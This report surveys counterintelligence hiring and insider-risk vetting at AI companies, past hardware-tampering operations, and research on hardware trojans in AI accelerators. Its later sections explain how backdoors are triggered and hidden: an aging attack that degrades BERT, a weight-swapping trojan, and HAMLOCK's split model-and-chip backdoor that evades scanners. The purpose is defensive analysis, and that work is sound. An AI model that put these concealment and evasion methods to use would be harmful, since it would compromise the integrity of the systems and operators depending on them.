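AI companies have begun to hire counterintelligence staff, whose job is to detect and frustrate spies. Anthropic hired 9 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to figures from the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs cited in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Fast-growing companies hire more of everyone, so the figures don't prove that security takes up a larger share of their effort. But the job requirements have also risen. Huxiu reports that OpenAI wanted an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience in early 2024, and that by late 2026 it was asking for eight years and a government security clearance.

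Some of Anthropic's recruits from the intelligence agencies work in "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff, according to Constantin. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also told employees to be careful outside the office, for example by avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. An engineer in Google's AI division told the New York Times that a woman approached him at a gym, claimed to come from near his home town and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her and was later told she was most likely a spy.

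Executives are harder to protect because they can overrule the people protecting them. Huxiu notes that corporate security teams have no veto. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security officer raises concerns, the executive "may already be emotionally invested". He recommends teaching executives to recognise manipulation and giving colleagues a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. After the Nvidia affair, a company could reasonably let its security chief take such concerns directly to the board.

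Companies can't see what intelligence agencies see, so they also depend on the government for warnings. Some executives complain that its help is often one-sided, while military investigators say they are helping companies guard against spies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*). The National Security Agency said in December 2026 that it was "collaborating with the labs" against foreign services that target their models, research and people (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Officials told the Washington Post that the CIA has also begun giving leading AI developers secret briefings on China's AI programmes, but the Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the briefings are (TechSpot, 2026, *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*).

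These statements don't fully answer the executives, because an agency can collaborate on its own terms and still fail to warn a company in time that a particular employee or acquaintance is suspect. The government has also sent mixed signals about its commitment. The Trump administration disbanded a strike force against technology theft that had brought charges in 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, IANS reports, and in November 2026 it announced a new task force against the misuse of advanced AI. Eichensehr (2026), in *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, wants Congress to find out whether other key companies are equally exposed and to press those companies and the government to improve their defences.

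### Do these programmes work?

Some controls are easy to test. A company can ask a trusted team to try to smuggle a dummy file past the data cap, and the government standard behind the SL5 draft calls for such exercises. No similar test shows whether vetting has kept out a spy, because a company rarely learns what a rejected applicant would have done.

The same standard refers to "compelling evidence" that conflicts with colleagues and other signs of discontent often come before some types of insider crime. That is a reason to watch for such signs, but it doesn't show that companies that do so lose fewer secrets. The evidence also applies more to angry employees than to spies, who have good reason to get along with their colleagues.

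The largest set of figures comes from defence contractors and universities that hold security clearances. According to IANS, the agency that oversees them identified about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, up from just over 2,700 in its previous report. Over the same period, reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to about 22,000. If those reports revealed all the attempts, about one report in eight was well founded, up from one in twelve. Reporting does uncover attempts, but the figures omit unreported ones and don't show how many of the 2,900 would have succeeded.

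AI companies are hiring more people to guard against insider threats, which is evidence that they are concerned and spending money on the problem. There is no good public evidence that this hiring has reduced theft, though companies with such evidence might well keep it secret.

### Suspicion by nationality

Even an accurate monitoring system will mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 employees are spies, and its software flags 80% of spies and 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 54 people, about 50 of them innocent. If investigators then give priority to people born in China, those employees will face most of the false accusations.

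The US Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to combat economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics with failing to disclose ties to China. A judge acquitted one of them, Anming Hu, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against another, Gang Chen, in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had seen no sign that prejudice drove its decisions, but accepted that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias.

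AI companies could easily repeat the mistake. After the arrest at OpenAI, the conservative website HotAir published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). The arrested engineer is a Saudi national, but prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, and one arrest is not enough to estimate how many foreign workers are spies.

Companies have good reason to ask about foreign recruitment, but nationality is a poor test of who is a threat. Those who favour tighter security reply that China recruits engineers inside American companies, as ITIF argues at length, and that a company would be foolish to ignore it. But the New York Times investigation also found threats from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors, and American citizens can be bought too. *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (DiMolfetta,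 2026) reports that in June 2026 prosecutors said fake consulting companies had persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information.

The SL5 draft ties its levels to jobs, which avoids the crudest version of the problem, but a rule that applies to everyone can still burden some people more than others. Someone with parents and old friends in Shanghai will have far more foreign contacts to report than a colleague from Ohio. A company can reduce the harm by requiring reports only of contacts that involve its work, money or an attempt at recruitment, and by letting someone outside the investigating team review accusations.

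Heavy suspicion may also drive away foreign researchers, who take their knowledge with them. The United States drove away the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen by accusing him of communist sympathies. He left for China in 1955 and went on to lead its missile programme. *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* (Kyzer, 2026) argues that federal agencies must recognise the risk from foreign spies without making it harder to recruit the people they need. AI companies must do the same, because they compete for a small number of researchers from all over the world.

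### Privacy, legal limits and slower research

Monitoring can spread from company computers into private life. Huxiu describes security officers who recommend looking into employees' social connections and finances, and even using lie detectors. According to IANS, some companies have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad, which would penalise people for their sex and marital status without any evidence against them. Close scrutiny can be defended for the few people who can reach the weights, such as SenL-5 custodians, because they accept it when they take the job. That defence is much weaker for most staff, and the government standard warns that using personnel records in this way raises serious privacy concerns and calls for lawyers to take part.

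The law also limits what private employers can find out about applicants. Federal law bars most of them from using lie detectors in hiring, and they can't search intelligence files. Lying on the SF-86, the government's security clearance questionnaire, is a federal crime, but someone who lies on a company's version mainly risks losing the job. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not be enough against the most capable states. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed agencies to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days and to include help with vetting, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Government vetting would be more thorough, but US security clearances are generally open only to citizens. Companies that also adopted that rule would shut out many of their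 best researchers.

Finally, security slows research. Scientists who are used to trying an idea within minutes would have to wait for tests and signatures before running code on the weights. The SL5 draft reduces this delay by allowing quick experiments outside the enclaves. But it also places every terminal on the protected network inside a secure room, where anyone below SenL-5 needs an escort. Taken literally, this means a SenL-4 researcher could not use a terminal without a SenL-5 colleague nearby. A laboratory would have to put much of its research staff through the strictest vetting or employ many escorts.

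The SL5 Task Force proposes doing the slow work early, such as constructing secure buildings and setting up vetting, so that a laboratory can switch to full protection within six months of deciding it needs to. Until then, the laboratory can do research at its usual speed, with weaker protection for the methods it discovers.

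## Has tampered hardware been used for spying or sabotage?

States have tampered with hardware to read other governments' messages, break into foreign networks and, in 2024, kill people. The evidence for these operations is strong because it comes from the intelligence services' own records, an official admission or dismantled equipment. The cases closest to AI rest on anonymous sources or suspicion, and no confirmed public case involves an AI developer.

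| Case | What was altered, or allegedly altered | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, 1970 to 2018 | Cipher machines | Documented by an internal CIA history and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry |
| US embassy in Moscow, 1976 to 1984 | Typewriters | Documented by the bugs themselves |
| NSA interdiction, by 2010 | Network equipment in transit | Documented by leaked NSA papers |
| Hezbollah's pagers, 2024 | Pagers and walkie-talkies | Officially attributed: Israel's prime minister acknowledged the pager attack |
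| ZBT routers, 2026 | Firmware | Documented implants, but no proof that anyone used them to spy |
| Supermicro, reports of 2018 and 2021 | Server boards and their firmware | Reported but disputed |
| Nvidia's H20 chip, 2025 | Unspecified "backdoors" | Suspected by a Chinese regulator, denied by Nvidia |

### Cipher machines, typewriters, routers and pagers

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, which scramble messages, to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought it for $5.75 million. Codebreakers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) helped design machines whose encryption looked sound but which they could break quickly. The Germans left the operation in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and two European broadcasters, ZDF and SRF, revealed the operation in 2020, drawing on an internal CIA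 history. Later that year, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed that Swiss intelligence had known about the weak machines since 1993.

Customers transmitted their own badly encrypted messages, which the NSA only had to intercept, so the machines never had to send anything to the CIA. Iran was suspicious enough to arrest one of the company's salesmen in 1992, and an American newspaper described the rigging in 1995, but the company denied everything and kept selling.

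The Soviet Union spied on the US embassy in Moscow by bugging its typewriters. In 1984 the NSA removed the embassy's office equipment, X-rayed it and eventually found bugs in 16 IBM typewriters, according to a history the agency later declassified. The bugs recorded what staff typed and sent it by radio to listeners nearby, so the Soviets could read a text before anyone encrypted it. Some of the bugs had been there for about eight years.

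The best evidence of interdiction comes from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who gave journalists thousands of the agency's documents in 2013. In an internal article from June 2010, an NSA manager explained how staff intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign targets, took it to a secret workshop, installed implants and sent it on. Photographs show employees opening a box marked Cisco. The manager called these "some of the most productive operations" of the agency's hacking unit because they gave it access to networks that were otherwise hard to enter. One implant first contacted the agency several months after staff installed it. Nobody has produced evidence that Cisco cooperated, and its chief executive complained to President Obama.

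Israel used altered equipment for sabotage. On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded almost simultaneously. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including at least two children, and wounded thousands. According to press investigations, Israeli agents had made the pagers themselves rather than intercepting a shipment, hidden explosive in the batteries and sold the pagers through front companies under a Taiwanese brand. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put some of them through airport-style scanners and found nothing. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, acknowledged two months later that he had approved the pager attack. The Washington Post reported that the walkie-talkies had also let Israel eavesdrop on Hezbollah for nine years before they exploded.

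### Implants in Chinese-made routers

In August 2026, researchers reported hidden remote-control programs, or implants, in routers made by Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics (ZBT), a Chinese manufacturer. In *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up*, a post for the security company VulnCheck, Baines identified the first implant in firmware for 20 models. It starts when the router boots, runs under the name of a normal part of the operating system, and contacts a server on the internet. It then carries out any command the server sends, with full control of the router. Because the router opens the connection, a firewall that blocks incoming traffic does not stop it. The implant doesn't verify the server's identity, and Baines took over a test router by impersonating the server.

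VulnCheck then bought an $88 router that a small New York company sold on Amazon under its own brand. In *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain*, Baines explains that its firmware dated from 2019 and lacked the first implant but contained two others. One waits for commands from the internet, and VulnCheck found 203 devices running it in 22 countries. The other can send users to false websites and pass on the password the router uses with its internet provider. Some routers with this second implant were trying to contact a web domain that nobody owned. VulnCheck registered the domain, and 392 devices contacted it. All but two were in China, and 83% were on China Mobile's network.

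The implants certainly exist, since other researchers can download ZBT's firmware and look for them, but their purpose is less certain. ZBT called the first one an "after-sales technical support tool" for use only with the customer's permission, but Baines found no way for a customer to give it. He concluded that the password-stealing implant was domestic Chinese surveillance technology, and Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* also says the surveillance seems aimed at the home market. That is plausible, but internet providers also manage customers' routers remotely, and VulnCheck's data doesn't show whether anyone sent commands to these devices, or who. There is no public proof of a Chinese operation against foreign buyers.

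Foreign buyers nevertheless own routers that a stranger can take over. They may never have heard of ZBT, because other companies sell its products under their own names. An AI company wouldn't run a model on an $88 router, but technicians use mobile-network routers as a backup connection to equipment. Baines advises organisations to check anything a contractor has installed.

### The dispute over Supermicro's boards

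Supermicro, a Californian company, makes servers, including many for AI. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added chips the size of a grain of rice to the company's motherboards during manufacturing. According to DCD, a data-centre news site, Bloomberg alleged that Amazon discovered the chips while it was considering buying Elemental Technologies, and told the FBI. Apple allegedly found one too and removed all its Supermicro servers. Krebs (2018) wrote that the chips were supposed to send data to the Chinese military. According to Prucková's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, Bloomberg put the number of affected organisations at about 30.

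According to Fortune (2018), Bloomberg said it had 17 sources, including government officials and company insiders, for the altered hardware and other elements of the attacks. Bloomberg did not name most of them, and it published no photograph of a chip taken from a customer's server. Five days later it reported another case, in which Yossi Appleboum, a security consultant, said he had found an implant in the network connector of a Supermicro server at an American telecoms company. Bloomberg did not identify the company, so outsiders could not check his account.

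The companies' denials were unusually specific. Apple (2018) said it had "never found malicious chips" in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident, and was not under a gag order. Its best guess was that the reporters had misunderstood a 2016 incident in which it found infected driver software on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. Apple had judged that infection accidental.

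In AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, Steve Schmidt, Amazon's security chief for cloud computing, said that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security review of Elemental, that the review found no altered hardware, and that Bloomberg had never seen it. He also denied that Amazon had found malicious chips in a Beijing data centre and sold the site to get rid of them. Amazon's Chinese partner had owned that data centre from the start.

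Supermicro (2018) hired an investigations firm to test a sample of boards, including the type in Bloomberg's article and some bought by the companies the article named. The firm found no malicious hardware. This is useful evidence against large-scale tampering, but Supermicro paid for the tests, and they could have missed tampering limited to a few boards.

The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, according to ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial*. Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, said he had seen no evidence of manipulation, and the NSA said it was "befuddled".

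In February 2021 the same two Bloomberg reporters made broader allegations. They wrote that the Pentagon had found thousands of its Supermicro servers sending network data to China in 2010, that the FBI had begun monitoring a few Supermicro employees in 2012, and that Intel had suffered a related attack in 2014. The government had supposedly kept quiet to study the attackers. Bloomberg did not accuse Supermicro of taking part. Its sources this time included executives who said that officials had briefed them. One said that the chip "was architected onto the final device" rather than crudely added.

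The new article also alleged a second method, which PC Perspective's *Announcing The Supermicro Spy Chip Sequel* (2021) describes as code hidden in the spare memory of BIOS chips, which hold the firmware that starts a computer. This method needs no extra chip, so the lack of a photograph is weaker evidence against it. But somebody could have copied the code and published an analysis, as VulnCheck did with the routers, and nobody has.

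Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the alleged 2010 incident had occurred. It acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a concern, which it could not verify but acted on. In 2019 it had admitted that intruders repeatedly got into its network between 2011 and 2018, though it said they had not affected its products. The intrusions make firmware tampering more plausible, but they are not evidence that anyone added chips in a factory.

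Most of the people who described the 2021 allegations had heard them from someone else. *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) quotes the security expert Matt Tait, who objected to the "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" and said Bloomberg should have published documents or dropped the story. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) thought such an attack plausible but argued that somebody would have photographed a chip if spies had planted them on a large scale. Eight years after the first article, no chip, authenticated photograph or laboratory analysis has appeared in public. Bloomberg has not retracted either article.

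Bloomberg's account of chips at Apple and Amazon is probably wrong. The denials alone don't prove this, because Crypto AG denied true reports for years. But spy agencies owned Crypto AG, while Apple and Amazon would have been victims with little reason to protect the attackers, and false statements to investors or Congress could have had serious legal consequences. Officials with a secret investigation to protect could have declined to comment instead of contradicting the story. American officials may still have investigated suspected tampering with Supermicro's firmware, but Bloomberg has not proved what they found.

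### The Supermicro indictment of 2026

In March 2026, federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, one of Supermicro's founders. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and two other men conspired to break export-control law, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Prosecutors do not allege that anyone altered a server's circuits or firmware, although some websites call this a tampering case. Prosecutors do not name the servers' manufacturer, but Fortune (2026) identifies it as Supermicro, which is not a defendant.

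The alleged scheme used a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use. It then had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. To deceive Supermicro's compliance team, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Before a government inspection, one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

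These details probably explain the talk of tampering. But the dummies stood in a warehouse to fool inspectors, and no customer ran an AI model on them. The case shows that an inspector can't trust a serial number on a sticker. The charges remain allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

### China's questions about the H20

China suspects American hardware too. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an accelerator designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

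The Chinese regulator gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia over the H20 chip, according to TRT World (2025). American lawmakers had called for tracking technology in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Neither is evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. If anything, the lawmakers' demand suggests that the chips did not yet have tracking technology. The regulator published no test results, although Chinese companies owned many H20s that its experts could have examined. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that under Chinese law a summons is not normally a penalty, and it is not a finding of guilt.

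Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The next week it also denied that its accelerators contain "kill switches" (Sun, 2025, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of ‘Kill Switches’ in AI Chips*). Nvidia has an interest in denying both, and customers cannot easily check a chip with tens of billions of transistors. China has an interest in persuading companies to buy Chinese chips. Its suspicion is understandable after the Snowden documents, but it has produced no public evidence to support it.

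### Has this happened to an AI developer?

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, has described the closest thing to a case of hardware tampering. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that officials and data-centre operators told the firm's researchers about an attack on a component of an American AI data centre, which would have shut down the whole site for months if it had succeeded. The researchers also described a possible attack costing $20,000 that could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. They withheld the method and did not name the component or the company. It is also unclear whether the real attack involved equipment altered before delivery, so it can't count as a confirmed case.

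The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that AI companies are safe, because victims have been bad at finding altered hardware. Leaks revealed Crypto AG's ownership and the NSA's interdiction. A tip from an ally prompted the search in Moscow, and the tampering with Hezbollah's pagers became known when they exploded. None of these victims publicly exposed the operation through a routine inspection, though some had good reason to be careful.

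### Why not just hack the company or bribe someone?

Nobody has published figures that would allow an exact comparison of the ways a spy could steal an AI company's secrets, so the following estimates are rough and rely on known cases and on what each method requires.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Risk of discovery | Precision | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking over a network | Low to high, but tools are reusable | Hours to months | Moderate; leaves logs but is easy to deny | High | Until the company finds and removes the intruder |
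| Recruiting an employee | Often low | Weeks to years | High; the person may report the approach or confess | High, within the person's access | Until the person leaves or loses access |
| Altering a server inside a data centre | Low, with someone on site | Days to weeks | Moderate; cameras may record it | Very high | Until someone replaces the part |
| Intercepting a shipment | Moderate | Days to alter it, then months before use | Low at first, but the altered part remains as evidence | High | Until someone replaces the part |
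| Altering a product's design or manufacture | High | Often more than a year | Low for each unit, but every copy is evidence | Poor, unless a trigger selects the victim | The life of the product |
| Secretly owning the supplier | High, though sales bring in money | Years | Low until someone talks | Moderate; the supplier chooses who gets which version | Possibly decades |

Sceptics can fairly say that tampering with hardware is usually a poor way to spy. Schneier points out that there are easier, more effective and less obvious ways to put backdoors in networking equipment. Linwei Ding took about 14,000 pages from Google, and no spy agency had to pay for a workshop or a front company. A spy who alters a chip's design may also wait more than a year for the first working copy, and by then the AI secrets he wanted may be out of date. Crypto AG's owners could wait longer because governments go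 on sending secret messages for decades.

It is also hard to deny responsibility for altered hardware. An intruder can delete malicious software, but a customer who finds a strange chip can photograph it, take it apart and publish the evidence. Even a false accusation can have serious consequences for the supplier's country. Supermicro moved manufacturing out of China because Bloomberg's report had worried its customers, according to DCD. A government that wants to sell chips and servers abroad would put a large industry at risk by altering them.

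Unlike an implant built for sabotage, one built for spying has to send information out. If an AI company caps outgoing traffic, an implant that is copying model weights faces the same limit as a human thief. The Moscow typewriters used their own radio transmitters to reach listeners nearby, but they sent only typed text, which takes up far less data than a model's weights.

Tampering with hardware can be less expensive than it seems. An NSA catalogue that Der Spiegel published in 2013 listed implants for computers and network equipment at prices from nothing to $250,000, not including the cost of getting them to the target. Tampering inside a data centre may be cheaper still. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, point out that more than 90% of public data centres rent space to several companies, whose servers may stand inches apart. Local contractors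 constantly replace equipment, and one of them could plant a device or swap in an altered part with far less effort than a complicated hack would take. Shah and Feldman argue convincingly that the opportunity exists, but they do not describe anyone doing this to an AI company.

The best reason to expect hardware attacks is that defenders can close off the easier methods. Governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG because they expected others to intercept their messages. Hezbollah adopted pagers because it feared that Israel had compromised its members' mobile phones. Both precautions required new equipment, which an adversary could supply. The NSA's manager valued tampering with equipment in transit because it reached networks that resisted other attacks. An AI company that moves its weights to an isolated network will still need to buy servers, and its own staff will install them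 inside the defences, including any that have been tampered with.

Attackers can also reach isolated computers without tampering with hardware. Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, reportedly reached an isolated plant on USB drives. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made it. A spy could also recruit one of the few people allowed into the isolated rooms. Each of these people is a risk for as long as they work there, whereas altering a server may require only brief access to it.

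Most AI companies are still easier to attack through their networks and staff than through their hardware, so they should spend money on fixing those weaknesses first. Hardware becomes a more likely target as companies approach SL4 and SL5, the levels of protection meant to stop capable states. But companies need to consider hardware security before then, because servers bought today may still be running when they need that protection. IAPS points out that building security into a data centre from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

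## What could a malicious change inside a chip do to an AI system?

A hardware trojan is much harder to see than a part added to a server because it sits among the billions of legitimate transistors inside a chip. It can affect everything that runs on the chip, and software often cannot detect when a processor gives wrong results. No public case involves a trojan in an AI accelerator, so the evidence comes from trojans that researchers have designed themselves, mostly in simulation or on small chips.

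### Triggers, payloads and aims

The trigger keeps a trojan's payload inactive while the manufacturer and the customer test the chip. It can be a counter that reaches its limit after a set number of calculations, or a circuit that responds to a rare combination of values. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a trade-off for attackers. An elaborate trigger is less likely to go off during a test, but it needs more circuitry, which an inspector may notice.

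How much an attacker can change depends on where he inserts the trojan. A chip designer, or a vendor who supplies a ready-made block, can add almost any circuit. The trojan becomes part of the official design, so there is no clean version to compare it with, as Warnecke, Speith and colleagues point out in *Evil from Within* (2023). An attacker at the factory receives only the finished layout and has to work out which wires matter. He can't enlarge the chip or move its parts, so anything he adds must fit into the gaps, but he makes his change after most of the checks on the design.

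A malicious change inside a chip, called a hardware trojan, can leak data. Any cap on outgoing traffic limits how much a trojan can leak, so an encryption key is a more practical target than model weights. A typical 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, though the thief must still obtain the encrypted weights some other way. A trojan can also give an ordinary program an administrator's powers, allowing it to read data it should not see.

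A malicious change can corrupt a chip's results, either by adding random errors or by producing a particular wrong answer. It can also disable the chip by blocking one essential signal, but the owner will notice immediately and will suspect sabotage if many chips fail together. A change that shortens the chip's life takes years to work, and the owner may mistake the damage for ordinary wear.

### Two early lessons in concealment

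Manufacturers control how transistors behave by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. In 2013 Becker and colleagues showed that someone at the factory could change the dopants in existing transistors so that part of the circuit was permanently stuck at 0 or 1. This adds no transistors, and every wiring layer still matches the design. One circuit they altered was based on the random-number generator in Intel's processors. Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict the numbers can guess the keys.

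Dopant trojans are less well hidden than Becker and colleagues thought. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, examined a specially made chip and found that an electron microscope or an ion beam can distinguish different dopants. But an inspector has to strip the chip down layer by layer to look, so he can't do this to a chip he wants to use. According to Yang and colleagues, ordinary testing is also more likely to reveal dopant trojans, because an attacker who can only alter existing transistors has difficulty making a sophisticated trigger.

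Yang and colleagues designed a tiny trojan that is unlikely to be triggered by accident. A trigger built from a digital counter takes hundreds of gates, the small circuits that each perform one logical operation. The researchers instead used an analog circuit about the size of a single gate, which gains a little electric charge whenever a nearby wire switches and slowly loses it again. Normal programs rarely switch that wire fast enough for the charge to build up. An attacker can write a program that does, and the trojan then gives that program full control of the processor.

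The researchers had this trojan, called A2, manufactured in real chips containing the OR1200, a simple open-source processor. The attack worked, and a varied set of ordinary programs did not set it off. The researchers needed real chips partly because the simulators that designers use for digital logic cannot represent such a trigger. They also found that, because chips vary slightly and temperatures change, a very strict trigger may never work on some chips, while a loose one may go off by accident.

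An attacker could use a dopant trojan to hide a malicious change without adding any circuitry, but had no good way to trigger it. A2 largely solved that problem.

### Spoiling results without knowing the model

An attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model to build a trojan that only makes an accelerator's answers worse. Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) demonstrated this in *FINN-Tro* on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. FINN is an open-source program that turns a small neural network into an FPGA circuit. The researchers assumed that an attacker had altered FINN but had never seen the customer's model or data.

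Their trojan counted the images that the accelerator classified. The most damaging version forced every answer from the fifth image onwards towards one chosen class. Accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on a network that reads handwritten digits, and from 84.19% to 10% on one that sorts small photographs. Both networks choose between ten answers, so they did no better than guessing. The trojan left the accelerator's speed almost unchanged and increased its use of each type of circuit resource by at most 7.49%. Milder versions reduced accuracy by as little as 0.9 percentage points.

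FINN's built-in check missed the trojan because it tests one input and then resets the circuit, so the count never reached five. A longer test would have caught this version, but an attacker could set the counter much higher. Ahmed and colleagues tested only these two small networks and plan to try deeper ones.

An attacker can also rely on the chip wearing out instead of using a counter. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes such an attack by a dishonest factory or design-block vendor. AI accelerators spend most of their time multiplying numbers, and their multipliers contain many small adders. Swapping an adder's inputs does not change the sum, but it does change how long each transistor is under electrical stress, which gradually makes transistors slower. The attacker chooses an input order that concentrates the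 stress on the transistors where a delay matters most.

A chip altered in this way has no extra parts and gives correct results when new. Designers leave a safety margin for normal wear, which in this study covered four years. The altered multipliers use up that margin early, and the chip then reads some results before the calculations are finished.

Heidary and Joardar simulated 8-bit multipliers made with a 22-nanometre process. After four simulated years, image-recognition networks lost an average of 51 percentage points of accuracy. A network that classifies chemical compounds lost 26 points, and BERT, an early transformer language model, lost 14. BERT was only classifying sentences as positive or negative, and the researchers expect larger losses on harder language tasks.

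These figures come from rewiring every adder in the multiplier, which makes it more likely that someone will notice the change. Rewiring only the adders on the slowest path still lowered one image network's accuracy by 40 points. The study modelled only one kind of wear and a fixed safety margin, and nobody has tested the attack on a chip that has actually aged.

### Choosing the wrong answer

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer needs to know more. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018), one of the earliest studies, describes an attack on small networks that read handwritten digits. The attack altered an average of 0.03% of the neurons, or calculating units, in one layer. The network then gave a chosen answer to a selected input, but its results on ordinary test images did not reveal the change.

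Engineers usually finish an accelerator before the model it will run exists, so an attacker tampering with the design can't yet know which weights to change. Warnecke and colleagues designed a trojan that does nothing until the attacker programs it. The attacker inserts it during design or manufacture, then later gets access to a working device, copies the model, works out which weights to change, and loads the replacements into the trojan. The accelerator then swaps in the replacements as the original weights arrive. The stored model remains intact, so checking its digital fingerprint doesn't reveal the swap.

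Warnecke and colleagues tested a hardware trojan in a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, running on an FPGA. By replacing 30 weights in a network that recognises traffic signs, they made it read stop signs as right-of-way signs whenever a certain pattern covered 6.25% of the image. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down. The 30 weights were 0.069% of the total, so the network had only about 43,000. The researchers think that states and multinational companies could carry out such an attack, but these attackers would need access at two very different times.

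HAMLOCK, an attack that researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida published in October 2025, moves most of the attack from the chip into the model. It creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only in response to a chosen cue. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker designs or makes the customer's accelerator and has full access to the model's weights. The customer may hand over its own model to be adapted to the accelerator, or may download one that the attacker has already altered.

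The attacker adjusts one to three neurons so that they produce unusually large numbers when a picture contains the cue, a three-by-three-pixel square. The altered model still identifies the picture correctly, but a small circuit in the accelerator detects the large numbers and raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer above all the others.

Amgain and colleagues tried this on three well-known image networks, LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and four sets of images, including traffic signs and ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The altered hardware gave the attacker's answer for 93% to 100% of the pictures with the square, compared with at most 0.6% on unaltered hardware. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than three percentage points.

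The added circuitry increased the chip's area by at most 0.10% and its power use by at most 3.39%. The highest power increase was on a very small accelerator, while the increase on the largest one was 0.01%. These figures are estimates from design software for a 45-nanometre process, since the researchers did not make a chip. They ran no hardware detection tests, which they considered impractical, but still call the trojan undetectable. They focused on small devices such as those in cars and explicitly excluded GPUs and ordinary processors.

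### Why separate inspections miss a split backdoor

HAMLOCK produces a wrong answer only when the altered model runs on the altered chip and the picture contains the square. Someone inspecting the model runs it on a trusted computer, where it gives the right answer even for a picture with the square. Neural Cleanse, a standard scanner, searches for a small pattern that changes a model's answer. It found nothing in HAMLOCK's models because the scan ran without the circuit that changes the answer.

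The extra circuit is hard to spot by inspecting the chip because it compares a few numbers and adds to another, which is normal in a chip built for arithmetic. Random test data are very unlikely to produce the numbers that activate it, and a different model may never produce them.

Testing the model and chip together is better, but the tester has to use the right cue, which only the attacker knows. Amgain and colleagues also tried two methods that look for signs of suspicious inputs in the complete system's answers, but neither did much better than guessing.

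An owner who still has the original weights can compare them with the accelerator's copy without knowing the cue. If the two differ, someone has altered the copy. Amgain and colleagues consider this impractical for a finished custom device, because the owner often can't read the weights back out. The comparison also doesn't help a customer whose model was already altered when they downloaded it.

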